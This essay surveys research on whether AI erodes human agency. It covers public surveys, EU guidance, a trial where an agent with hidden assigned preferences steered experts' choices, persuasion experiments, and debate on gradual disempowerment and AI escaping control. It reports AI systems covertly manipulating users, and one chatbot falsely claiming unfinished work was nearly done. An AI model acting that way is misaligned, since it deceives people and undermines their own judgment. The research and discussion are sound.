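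The public worried more about some other human traits than about agency. Fifty-five percent expected mostly negative change in social and emotional intelligence, and 53 percent expected it in people's willingness to think deeply about complex ideas. For decision-making and problem-solving, 48 percent expected mostly negative change and 16 percent mostly positive, so people were slightly more hopeful about AI's effect on how well they decide than about its effect on their independence.

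The survey defines agency as acting independently in the world, which is a stricter standard than acting for one's own reasons. By that definition, an MD-80 pilot who relies on a colleague and a set of markers has less agency than someone who flies alone from memory, though she is more likely to land safely. People who expect to depend more on AI could reasonably answer that their independence will shrink, even if they also expect to achieve more of what they want. The experts who call for stronger institutions would not be satisfied with independence, because they want people to have more help from courts and regulators.

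In *Human Purpose in Peril*, a 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, nearly two-thirds of American adults said that AI's advance is likely to undermine people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking. That figure covers several concerns, so it isn't comparable with the previous year's 49 percent. Daily users of AI also said that they personally found it useful. They could be right on both counts, because a tool can help each of its users while changing what employers, schools and banks expect of everyone. They may also be mistaking usefulness for control, an error Zalmanson warns of.

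In June 2026, 52 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the increasing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, report how much say people think they have over whether a doctor or other provider uses AI in their care, based on the same June survey of 3,488 respondents. Fifty-three percent said not much or none, 16 percent said some, and 17 percent said quite a bit or a great deal. Sixty-three percent wanted more say, three times as many as were comfortable with what they had.

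Of these people, 16 percent said that a provider had used AI in their care, 37 percent said none had, and 46 percent weren't sure. College-educated people were more likely to say yes but no less likely to be unsure. Among those who knew that a provider had used AI, about a fifth said they understood very or extremely well how it was used. A patient who doesn't know that a program has read her scan can't ask for a second reading, so in this case not knowing is enough to deprive her of control.

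Seventy-two percent of respondents thought it very or extremely important that a provider tell them about any use of AI. About 80 percent wanted to know if AI was helping with a diagnosis, a scan or the explanation of a lab result, and 56 percent wanted to know even if it was only scheduling appointments. Telling patients would be a start, but it would not give them the say most of them want. If the only hospital in town uses a program to read every scan and tells its patients so, they can still only accept the program or go elsewhere.

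Yam and colleagues also found that 60 percent of white adults said they had little or no say, compared with 43 percent of Black, 42 percent of Asian and 40 percent of Hispanic adults. White adults may have expected more control, or been more aware of what they lack, so the difference doesn't show that they have less. A survey can measure whether people feel they have a say, but to learn whether they do, a researcher would have to see what happens when they object.

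These patients knew they wanted control themselves, but the expert groups that advise governments have been less specific about who should have it.

### Whose agency do official advisers mean?

In 2018, the European Commission appointed a group of experts to advise it on AI. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) set out seven requirements for AI systems, and the first is human agency and oversight. The guidelines are not binding, but the requirement influenced the AI Act's rules on oversight.

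The group divided the requirement between two sets of people, assigning agency to users and oversight to whoever runs the system. Users should be able to make informed decisions about an AI system and, where possible, challenge it. The group regarded the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision as central to this agency. It also described three forms of oversight. A person can intervene in every decision, though the group admitted that this is often neither possible nor desirable. She can instead take part in designing the system and monitor how it works, or she can oversee its wider effects and decide when and whether to use it.

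In the refused loan, the clerk would be the person who intervenes in each decision. The bank's risk department might monitor the model, and its managers decide whether to use one at all. They could all do their jobs well without giving the applicant any agency. She has to rely on the human agency half of the requirement, where the word "users" fits her badly, since the bank uses the scoring system on her. The group counted people who deal with a system indirectly as users, so she is probably included. But a company that reads "human agency and oversight" as a single item might conclude that appointing an overseer meets the requirement.

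More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report discusses human control under two headings. Loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control, is among the risks from malfunctions. Human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them, is discussed with effects on jobs under the risks to society as a whole.

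Separating the two risks is useful because either could occur without the other. A company could keep perfect control of an assistant that a billion people consult, and use it to steer them towards its own products. Those people may then make less informed choices. An AI system could also escape from its developer and sit unnoticed on a server for a month while everybody chose as freely as before. A government that concentrated on keeping AI systems under control might conclude that it had protected human control because some human still controlled each system.

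Autonomy in this sense belongs to each person who uses AI. This definition fits Irene, who relies on an adviser, better than it fits the loan applicant, who made an informed choice to apply but was then subject to someone else's decision. Bengio and colleagues also limited the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had included. An ordinary credit score would raise both issues, but few people would call it frontier AI. Their work synthesizes research and makes no policy recommendations, so they did not have to say who should protect whose autonomy.

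On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and European Group on Ethics published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, whose subtitle refers to governance for "safety, security and human agency". They argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. They advise the EU not to compromise its existing laws, to let low-risk uses of AI advance faster than high-risk ones, and to build its own capacity to evaluate AI systems. They also want continuous monitoring, with people reporting incidents and learning from near misses.

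The advice on existing laws came while governments and the European Parliament were still considering changes to the GDPR. Taken at face value, it counts against weakening Article 22, though the advisers name only the AI Act in their abstract.

The abstract ends by listing human agency among the things to safeguard, along with security, fundamental rights and democratic accountability. The advisers do not say there whose agency they mean, but their recommendations give some indication. They ask for stronger human oversight of systems that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse, which would strengthen the agency of the people who operate or supervise those systems. They also want Europe to depend less on foreign companies and to have the expertise to judge AI systems independently, which would protect Europeans' ability to govern themselves collectively. Both kinds of agency are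 worth protecting, and a public body with its own experts could inspect the bank's model in ways an applicant cannot. But even if Europe built and evaluated its own scoring systems, banks could still refuse its citizens loans without explanation.

Eleven days later, DG Humana, a small American non-profit, raised the same issue in *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). The paper describes an imaginary clerk in a housing office who oversees a program that ranks applicants. Each morning she gets a list of 200 names, each with a one-line reason. She may move any name up or down, and her employers tell her that this is the safeguard. She has forty minutes for the list, or twelve seconds a name. She can't see what the program left out or how it arrived at the reasons, and the applicants can't speak to her.

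DG Humana asks whether advisers want to protect the agency of the operator, the overseer or the person the system affects. Under the joint statement's recommendations, the housing office might have to test its program more thoroughly and give the clerk more time and better information, so that she would have a real chance of noticing a problem with the list. But if the program had left out an applicant's disability because the form had no box for it, the clerk could not find that out from the list. The applicant could easily tell her, if the office gave applicants a way to do so.

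## Whether people who decide with AI still make the decision

The housing clerk in DG Humana's example has twelve seconds for each name, so she is unlikely to change much on her list. Professionals who spend an hour with an AI agent, and can question it whenever they like, have a far better chance of making up their own minds. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial from October 2026 that tested how far they do so.

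### An agent with a secret preference

The 50 participants worked in causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to find out what effect something had. Anthropic, which makes the agent, summarized the trial in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). According to that summary, people usually assume that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

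Each participant received data about a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it. The board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 percent, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means roughly "AI quietly leads experts astray".

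*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four analytical decisions that participants faced before making a recommendation. They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. They could compare farms' productivity after adjusting for other differences between the farms, or compare how much each group's productivity had changed over time. They could assess the service for all members or only for the farms that had enrolled, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. A competent analyst could defend either option in each case.

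For each participant, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each decision, including the final recommendation. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report whose title means "Experts follow the agent without noticing", explains that the researchers used hidden instructions to tell the agent which option to favour. They also told it to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to switch sides if the data clearly supported the other option. The participants didn't know that the researchers had assigned the agent a side.

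### From 14 percent to 86 percent

In the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86 percent of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have chosen that option about half the time.

Suppose an analyst is choosing between yield per hectare and yield per dollar, and 86 percent of the time she chooses the measure the agent favours. She then chooses yield per hectare 86 percent of the time if the agent favours it, and 14 percent of the time if the agent favours yield per dollar. Herdağdelen and colleagues report this difference of 72 percentage points as the effect of changing the agent's preference.

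In general, the effect in percentage points is twice the percentage rate of agreement, minus 100. Agreement of 50 percent means no influence, 75 percent means an effect of 50 points, and 100 percent means that the coin determines every choice. The formula works even if people accept one preference more readily than the other. If analysts followed the agent 96 percent of the time when it favoured hectares but only 76 percent when it favoured dollars, average agreement would still be 86 percent, and the chance of choosing hectares would still rise by 72 points, from 24 to 96 percent.

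If we assume that nobody deliberately does the opposite of what the agent suggests, the 72 points are also the percentage of decisions in which the analyst would have followed the agent's suggestion whichever way the coin landed. In the other 28 percent, she would have chosen the same option regardless of the suggestion. The agent's suggestion matches her choice by chance in half of those, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of agreement.

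KIberblick reports that when the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a side, they switched to the agent's side in 60 percent of cases. Disagreement raised the switching rate by 53 percentage points, so about 7 percent switched when the agent agreed with them. But in 77 percent of decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position, and in 39 percent the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

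According to IT之家, participants' research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how much the agent influenced them. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, such as one between senior and junior analysts.

### The recommendation was mostly settled earlier

The agent's preference about the final recommendation seems to have mattered much less. It raised the chance that a participant would recommend a given policy by an estimated 17 percentage points, equivalent to participants following the agent 58 or 59 percent of the time. If the preference had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.069). Researchers usually require fewer than 5, so the trial does not establish a direct effect on the recommendation. It does not rule one out either, because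 each participant made only one recommendation.

Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could get people to recommend a policy that went against their own estimate. The estimated effect was 23 points, but it was even less certain (p = 0.110).

The technical details largely settled the important decision, so these results don't show that the experts kept that decision for themselves when they left the details to the agent. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The four coin flips have sixteen possible outcomes, with only about three participants for each, so a larger trial would have to confirm the 82 percent.

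If the pattern holds, it complicates a popular way of dividing work with AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the same coding agent that the trial used. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. In the farming task, choosing between hectares and dollars looks like a decision about how to do the work, but such choices strongly influenced what the participants told the cooperative to do, just as the bank's threshold strongly influences what its clerk writes to an applicant.

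### Why a feeling of control is poor evidence

Afterwards, 52 percent of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They also remembered most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. According to KIberblick, nobody suspected that the agent had been assigned its views, and participants who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

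They may all have been careful and honest. An analyst can remember which option she chose and why it seemed sensible, but not what she would have chosen if the agent had argued for the other one, because that never happened. Whether she controlled the decision depends on how those two choices compare. The researchers could make this comparison because similar people got opposite advice depending on the coin toss, but they can't tell which individuals would have chosen differently.

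The 72 points measure how much control someone gained by setting the agent's preference. The participants also had control, because they could have chosen the other option and gone ahead with it. They mostly didn't use that control, like people who never change a search engine's default settings.

People also misjudge what influences them when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents averaged seven to nine years' experience, but the listing price affected their valuations as much as it affected undergraduates'. The undergraduates admitted this, while most of the estate agents insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their own judgment.

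### What the trial leaves open

The trial may overstate the influence of an ordinary agent, because the researchers told this one to take a side. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, which an agent without such instructions might do more often. But the agent still favored certain options when the researchers assigned it no preferences, choosing the same five in 91 percent of runs.

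KIberblick reports other limitations. The researchers used a single task with artificial data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not the field. A farm economist, by contrast, might already have a firm opinion about yield per hectare. Almost a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so the registration is a weaker guarantee than usual that they hadn't adjusted the plan to fit the data.

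Both options were always defensible, so the trial can't show whether people would have rejected bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues that comes closer to testing this. The 233 participants faced everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser, which in some cases had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option.

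The advisers with a hidden aim multiplied users' odds of preferring a worse option by roughly 5 to 8. For someone who started with a 20 percent chance of preferring it, multiplying the odds by 5 would raise the chance to about 56 percent. Depending on the adviser and the type of decision, 76 to 87 percent of users still called these advisers helpful.

People may be just as unaware when an agent acts for them and does the job badly. In Anthropic's Project Deal experiment, Claude interviewed volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what price, and AI agents then traded for them. Some people had a stronger model and others a weaker one. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the weaker agents got clearly worse prices, but the people they represented rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, against 4.05 for those with the stronger model. Of 28 people who had both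 models in different rounds, 11 preferred the round with the weaker one.

### People who feel more capable

Although feelings are poor evidence of control, asking people whether AI has increased their agency can still be informative, because they know things about their lives that a one-hour experiment can't capture, including what they could not do before. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used chatbots every day. Google, which makes one of the chatbots, funded the study.

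Between April and July 2025, participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI. The researchers then interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours, and often looked through participants' recent AI conversations with them. They interviewed twelve participants again with a friend or relative present, which could reveal differences between what people said they did and what others saw. They also held remote follow-up conversations with twelve participants.

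People most often reported a stronger sense of agency. They felt better able to complete tasks, think clearly, manage their emotions and deal with other people. A few also felt better able to deal with institutions. Koh, a parent in Singapore whose son has autism, had not known what to ask about support services but now felt able to test whether clinicians were worth consulting.

Mistakes seldom stop these users from relying on AI. Rhonda, an American business owner, had to prepare an investor presentation herself when her chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting, after repeatedly telling her that the work was nearly finished. She kept using it. She credited AI with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, which mattered more to her than the failed presentation work.

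Beacock and colleagues found that participants who felt more capable personally often felt no more able, or even less able, to affect systems or bring about collective change. They generally did not think using AI helped them shape the labour market, government or technology itself. Elsa, an actor and writer in Germany, felt powerless over what AI would do to society and said, "I can't stop it."

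Both feelings could be accurate. Koh might choose better clinicians without having any more say in which services the state provides.

The personal gains are harder to assess because they come from people's own accounts. Some are tangible. One man fixed a door after a chatbot identified a part from a photograph, and a flight attendant began making music as a DJ. But the interviews can't show what either would have done without AI, and the trial shows that people can sincerely misjudge its role. The researchers warn that some gains may be illusory or may weaken skills people will need later.

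People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains. Angela, who had lost a parent and drifted away from her friends, called her chatbot an adviser and a "big sister". Isaac, a young man in Singapore who had long felt in charge of his life, reported no gain. AI may be most helpful to people with the least support, but they also have the fewest people to tell them when its advice is bad.

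The study was not designed to represent all users, and its participants mostly used chatbots because agents that carry out long tasks were not yet common.

### When people hand over their judgment

*Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, so its evidence does not depend on what people later tell an interviewer. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. Deferring to an AI system does not by itself count as disempowerment, because a person can defer and still believe, value and do what she would endorse on reflection.

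A conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured potential for disempowerment. They had Claude rate each relevant conversation from none to severe. A conversation would be rated severe if, for example, the assistant confirmed a user's belief in a government plot against her, or a user said she trusted only the assistant's ethical guidance. When the researchers compared these ratings with human ones, more than 95 percent were within one level.

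Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Mild potential was much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

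A smaller number of conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. In about 720 of the 1.5 million, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in about 270, a user appeared to have done something at odds with her values. Some users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and a typical comment was "It wasn't me."

Most of these users had asked the assistant who was right, what to say and what to do, and it told them. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others. Their ratings fell below average once there were signs that their actions or value judgments had suffered, but users who had acted on false beliefs remained pleased. They were judging the conversation by the beliefs it had encouraged. The same difficulty arises in asking Benson's student whether she minds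 where her ideas about beauty came from, because she would judge by those ideas.

*Who's in Charge?* and the farming trial measure different things, so the low rates in the first do not conflict with the 86 percent in the second. *Who's in Charge?* filtered out purely technical conversations at the start and could detect actual harm only if users showed signs of it. The analysts in the farming trial had no regrets and did not know that anything had happened. By the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, they may not have been disempowered, because their beliefs could be accurate and their choices consistent with their values.

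Delegating an important task also doesn't by itself amount to disempowerment. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on another study, in which people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations. If delegating such tasks were enough to disempower people, disempowerment would be the normal result of using Claude.

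Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share that were worrying appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say whether the assistants changed, the users changed, or different people started leaving ratings.

### Do assistants leave the decision to the user?

An assistant can make it easier or harder for people to keep a decision. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, test six behaviours that they think support agency. For each one, they used a language model to write 500 messages from imaginary users. A second model then scored the assistants' replies by deducting points for specified faults. The averages for 25 models were low to moderate:

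| Behaviour | What an assistant must do to score well | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for important information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to a user who asks the assistant to make it | 39.2% |
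| Encourage learning | Guide a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become, for example, the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall and scored 59.5 percent on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 17.8 percent for xAI's, but they scored lowest on respecting unusual values, at 25.1 percent. Several of the latest models in the test asked clarifying questions far more often than older ones, but Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from around 90 percent for its Claude 3.5 models to between 12 and 24 percent for Claude 4.

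It is debatable whether each behaviour supports agency. A woman who has thought for months about leaving her job and wants a frank recommendation may feel patronised if an assistant refuses to give one. The 468 people who rated 900 of the replies often disagreed with one another, and the scoring model agreed with their average more closely than individual raters did. Sturgeon and colleagues present the scores as a diagnosis and discourage developers from trying to maximise them. They tested only replies to single messages, and their newest models date from 2025, so the scores may not describe the assistants people use now.

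The analysts in the farming trial seldom heard the best case for the option the assistant did not favour, and presenting that case is not one of the six behaviours. The paper on the trial suggests that agents could present it, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Turner, a data scientist, thinks users can get much of the benefit by writing standing instructions for an agent to state its choices explicitly and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. These remedies are plausible, but the trial did not test them.

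### When advice makes decisions better

Much professional work has right answers, and in such work AI advice can help people do what they are trying to do. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts decide which suspicious emails are fraudulent. Analysts with the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many fraudulent emails per minute as a control group, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77 percent. The agent helped by putting the most urgent emails first and explaining its verdicts. Microsoft was testing its own product, but the analysts' aim was to catch fraud, and their decisions served that aim better with the agent's help.

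AI also seems to have improved the work in the farming task. IT之家 reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. The article does not explain how the researchers chose the people who worked without AI, so differences between the groups may account for some of the gap. Even so, an analyst could reasonably prefer a sound analysis for which the agent chose the measure of yield to a flawed one for which she chose it herself.

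The improvement is less secure if people can no longer judge the work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals using the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked what the agent produced, even if they finished less. The study is small, but it suggests that getting a correct answer sometimes takes longer.

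Checking for errors would not have protected the participants in the farming trial, because the agent's choices were not errors. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, argues that people who delegate data analysis need to know which methods the agent used and whether others could reproduce the results. The participants mostly knew which methods they had used, but they would also have needed to know how the result would change with the method they had not used.

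There is less evidence that AI advice widens people's options. Koh and the flight attendant say it did, but none of these experiments counted the options people considered with and without the advice.

### What the rival views predict

People can agree with an adviser every time without losing agency. The MD-80 pilots always follow their speed card, and they would be worse pilots if they improvised. The card's speeds depend on the plane's weight, so pilots who follow it are responding to something that matters. In the farming trial, the agent's preference depended on a coin flip. We therefore learn more about a decision from what would have changed it than from how often the person agreed. A person who would have chosen differently given different evidence may be following good advice, but if a change in the adviser's arbitrary preference would have changed her choice, the adviser has determined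 it.

Both can be true of the same person. The trial varied the agent's preference but not the quality of the evidence, so it can't show how many participants would have resisted a bad argument.

Latour would expect a change in the tool to change what the person does, as it did for the man with the gun, and the 72 points support him. They don't support Krieger's claim that individual agency is a myth. People who had already taken a side kept to it in 40 percent of the cases where the agent disagreed with them. Latour could answer that each analyst formed a different arrangement with her agent, but to explain why one analyst kept to her side and another didn't, he would have to say something about the analyst.

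The participants could explain their choices, as someone who thinks only persons are full agents would expect. But many would probably have given the opposite reasons if the coin had landed the other way. Being able to give reasons may still make them agents, but their explanations are poor evidence that they controlled the outcome. Likewise, an organisation is mistaken if it treats an expert's signature as proof of independent judgment.

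For this view, it matters whether the participants were persuaded or just went along with the agent. A person who weighs an argument and accepts it has made a judgment, whoever thought of the argument first. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave the question open. Another trial could help answer it by having some agents state a preference without giving reasons. If people followed those agents just as often, persuasion could not explain much of the effect.

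The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that agency consists only of what people attribute to one another. Most participants attributed the recommendation to themselves and hardly any mentioned the agent, so readers of their explanations would also have attributed it to the participants. The coin still influenced the analysis. Timaite and Castelle can accept this as influence rather than agency, but they would then need another way to describe what the participants failed to notice.

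Relational views predict that the adviser's behaviour and the user's circumstances will make a difference. Beacock and colleagues' findings about people with unstable lives fit this prediction, though their interviews can't establish the cause. The farming trial complicates it. The participants had an adviser like Petra's, which would have answered their questions, but in 39 percent of decisions they behaved like Irene after she stopped asking any.

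Even without AI, an analyst may prefer yield per hectare because her first employer used it, which is hardly less arbitrary than tossing a coin. But fifty analysts will often have different habits because they have had different employers. If they all use an agent that makes the same choices in 91 percent of runs, they may all reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such a false consensus. Each analyst could defend her own report, but the cooperative would have no way of knowing that the fifty opinions depended largely on one agent's choices.

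## Whether control passes to machines, companies or institutions

If fifty analysts reach the same conclusion because they used the same agent, they have lost some control over the result, but it is not clear who has gained it. Anthropic could retrain the agent to use a different measure of yield, but there is no sign that anyone there had a view about crop yields. Writers on AI give three accounts of where such control goes. It may pass to the companies and states that own the systems, it may pass to nobody, or most of it may stay with people because organisations change too slowly to give it away.

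### Companies and states that set the options

Shoshana Zuboff, who taught at Harvard Business School, made the best-known case against technology's owners in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She told the Harvard Gazette that companies treat private experience as free raw material, turn it into data about behaviour, and sell businesses predictions of what people will do. She says Google was the first to learn how to collect more of this data than its services needed.

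A prediction is worth more if it comes true, so companies have a reason to steer people as well as watch them. In *All-seeing glass eye*, Outlook Business' extract from the book, Zuboff calls the network of devices that record and modify behaviour "Big Other" and the resulting power "instrumentarian". Unlike a totalitarian ruler, who wants people to believe in him, a company with this kind of power doesn't care what people believe as long as they click or buy.

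States can own surveillance systems or use the data that companies collect, so elected governments are not necessarily opponents of surveillance companies. Zuboff, in *Notes from the New Frontier of Power*, makes them sound like natural opponents by describing a global contest between surveillance capitalism and democracy. Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, finds it striking that Zuboff's book won the approval of Barack Obama, who had presided over a major expansion of mass surveillance.

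An experiment on search engines gives a rough measure of how much power comes from choosing the default. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 people who searched the web on desktop computers, nearly all with Google. The researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted as their default and helped them set it up. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users chose Microsoft's Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two days, and 81 percent accepted. Nobody told these people to switch back, and two months later 46 percent of those who had accepted, or more than a third of everyone who got the offer, were still using Bing.

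When the researchers asked these people why they had stayed with Bing, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy, and 38 percent said they preferred it. Whoever sets the default effectively decides for the first group, although any of them could change it. Those who preferred Bing fit Zuboff's account less well, because they learned that they preferred it by using the new default. Allcott and colleagues also found that most people prefer Google. They estimate that making Bing the default on every browser would leave the average user worse off by $73 a year.

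An AI assistant can influence people's choices more by promoting an option than by merely listing it first. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one, about as many as would by chance. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8 percent, with a chatbot that showed these books first but described them neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2 percent chose one.

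Warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced that share only to 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A chatbot instructed to hide its aim persuaded fewer people, 40.7 percent, but they were very bad at identifying which books it had promoted. People who had used a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. Most of those who kept it did not change their minds after the researchers revealed what had happened. A company could therefore change what people buy without making them dissatisfied, so a lack of complaints would be a poor measure of how much power it was using.

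The researchers told these chatbots to sell, so the experiment shows what a company could do with an assistant. It doesn't show what any company does, which outsiders can seldom find out. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes large social media platforms as walled gardens, where independent researchers can rarely run experiments and don't know which ones the platforms run themselves. It also points out that a few such platforms control what billions of people see.

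### A system that nobody steers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how people could lose control without any person or company setting out to take it. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. A government that lives on income tax has to keep its citizens productive, and one that relies on human soldiers and police has to give orders they will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may do more than elections to keep states responsive, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

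A future state that lives on taxes from AI profits has been compared to today's "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income and have less need to listen to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and still is one, so good institutions may outlast the needs that helped to create them.

AI reduces the need for people, and competition pushes organisations to replace them. Suppose one bank has clerks who can approve low-scoring applicants, and another has an AI agent that handles every loan at a tenth of the cost. If customers and investors move to the second bank, the first has to copy it or shrink, even if its managers would rather keep the clerks. Armies and ministries face similar pressure from rival states. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American national income for over a century. If that share fell towards zero, most people would lose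 their influence as workers, and much of their influence as customers and taxpayers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to pay everyone an income would not solve the problem. People would depend on the state for money just as it stopped relying on their taxes and was losing its practical reasons to please them. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the text AI systems process, concludes that governments should pass such a tax early, while they still have an incentive to.

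People could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its bank or ministry asked. An AI agent or a bank that refused to compete would lose its place to another, so it would be misleading to say that control had passed to the machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people might keep formal authority after losing real influence. It counts the loss as permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain that influence.

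*Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI agents. In this early stage, such teams might win because they are faster, even though their work no longer reflects what their human members value. The economy could then drift away from what people value while a person still approves every decision. The farming analysts came close to this because they mostly followed their agent.

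### Would the powerful lose control too?

The researcher Tom Davidson accepts many of these steps but doubts the conclusion. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that people who own companies and computers would still receive the income from AI after wages had disappeared. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI systems were truthful and did what they asked, these people would learn of the danger in time, and they are few enough to agree on how to avoid it. If everyone else lost power, they would lose it to this small group. Davidson guesses that this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by AI with aims nobody wanted, is about ten times more likely than well-behaved AI leaving all humans powerless.

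Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument can answer that holding an office is different from controlling what is done in its name. British officials still collect customs duties for His Majesty, who has almost no say in how high they are or what the money pays for. A chief executive might likewise end up approving whatever keeps the company competitive. But English kings noticed when they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war to keep his before Parliament's side executed him. His example suggests that people at the top would resist losing control, though it hardly shows that they would succeed.

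Davidson also thinks a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond, with better AI to help. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit says he encountered a similar response among AI safety researchers, who expect future AI to handle the problem. The better reply is that the process gradually removes the tools people would use to correct it. For example, a union that can threaten to strike when AI does a fifth of its members' work loses that leverage once AI does nearly all of it.

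Some critics question whether losing control would be bad. Davidson says people are selfish and often incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to trustworthy AI could be a grave mistake. Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post by Kulveit, compares humanity to the aristocracy, which lost influence as economies grew, a change few people now regret. The comparison leaves out that aristocrats could still vote, sue and stand for office, so they could object if the new arrangement treated them badly. A patient who lets her doctor decide can also change her mind, which a society could not do if it had no way to take its decisions back.

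The strongest objection to the forecast comes from sociology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, although people usually organise when a technology threatens them. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might restrain them. This explains why resistance could fail without showing that failure is inevitable. Jedlička's own view is not reassuring either, since he expects that the anticipation of very powerful AI could itself cause severe social conflict.

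### Organisations that change slowly

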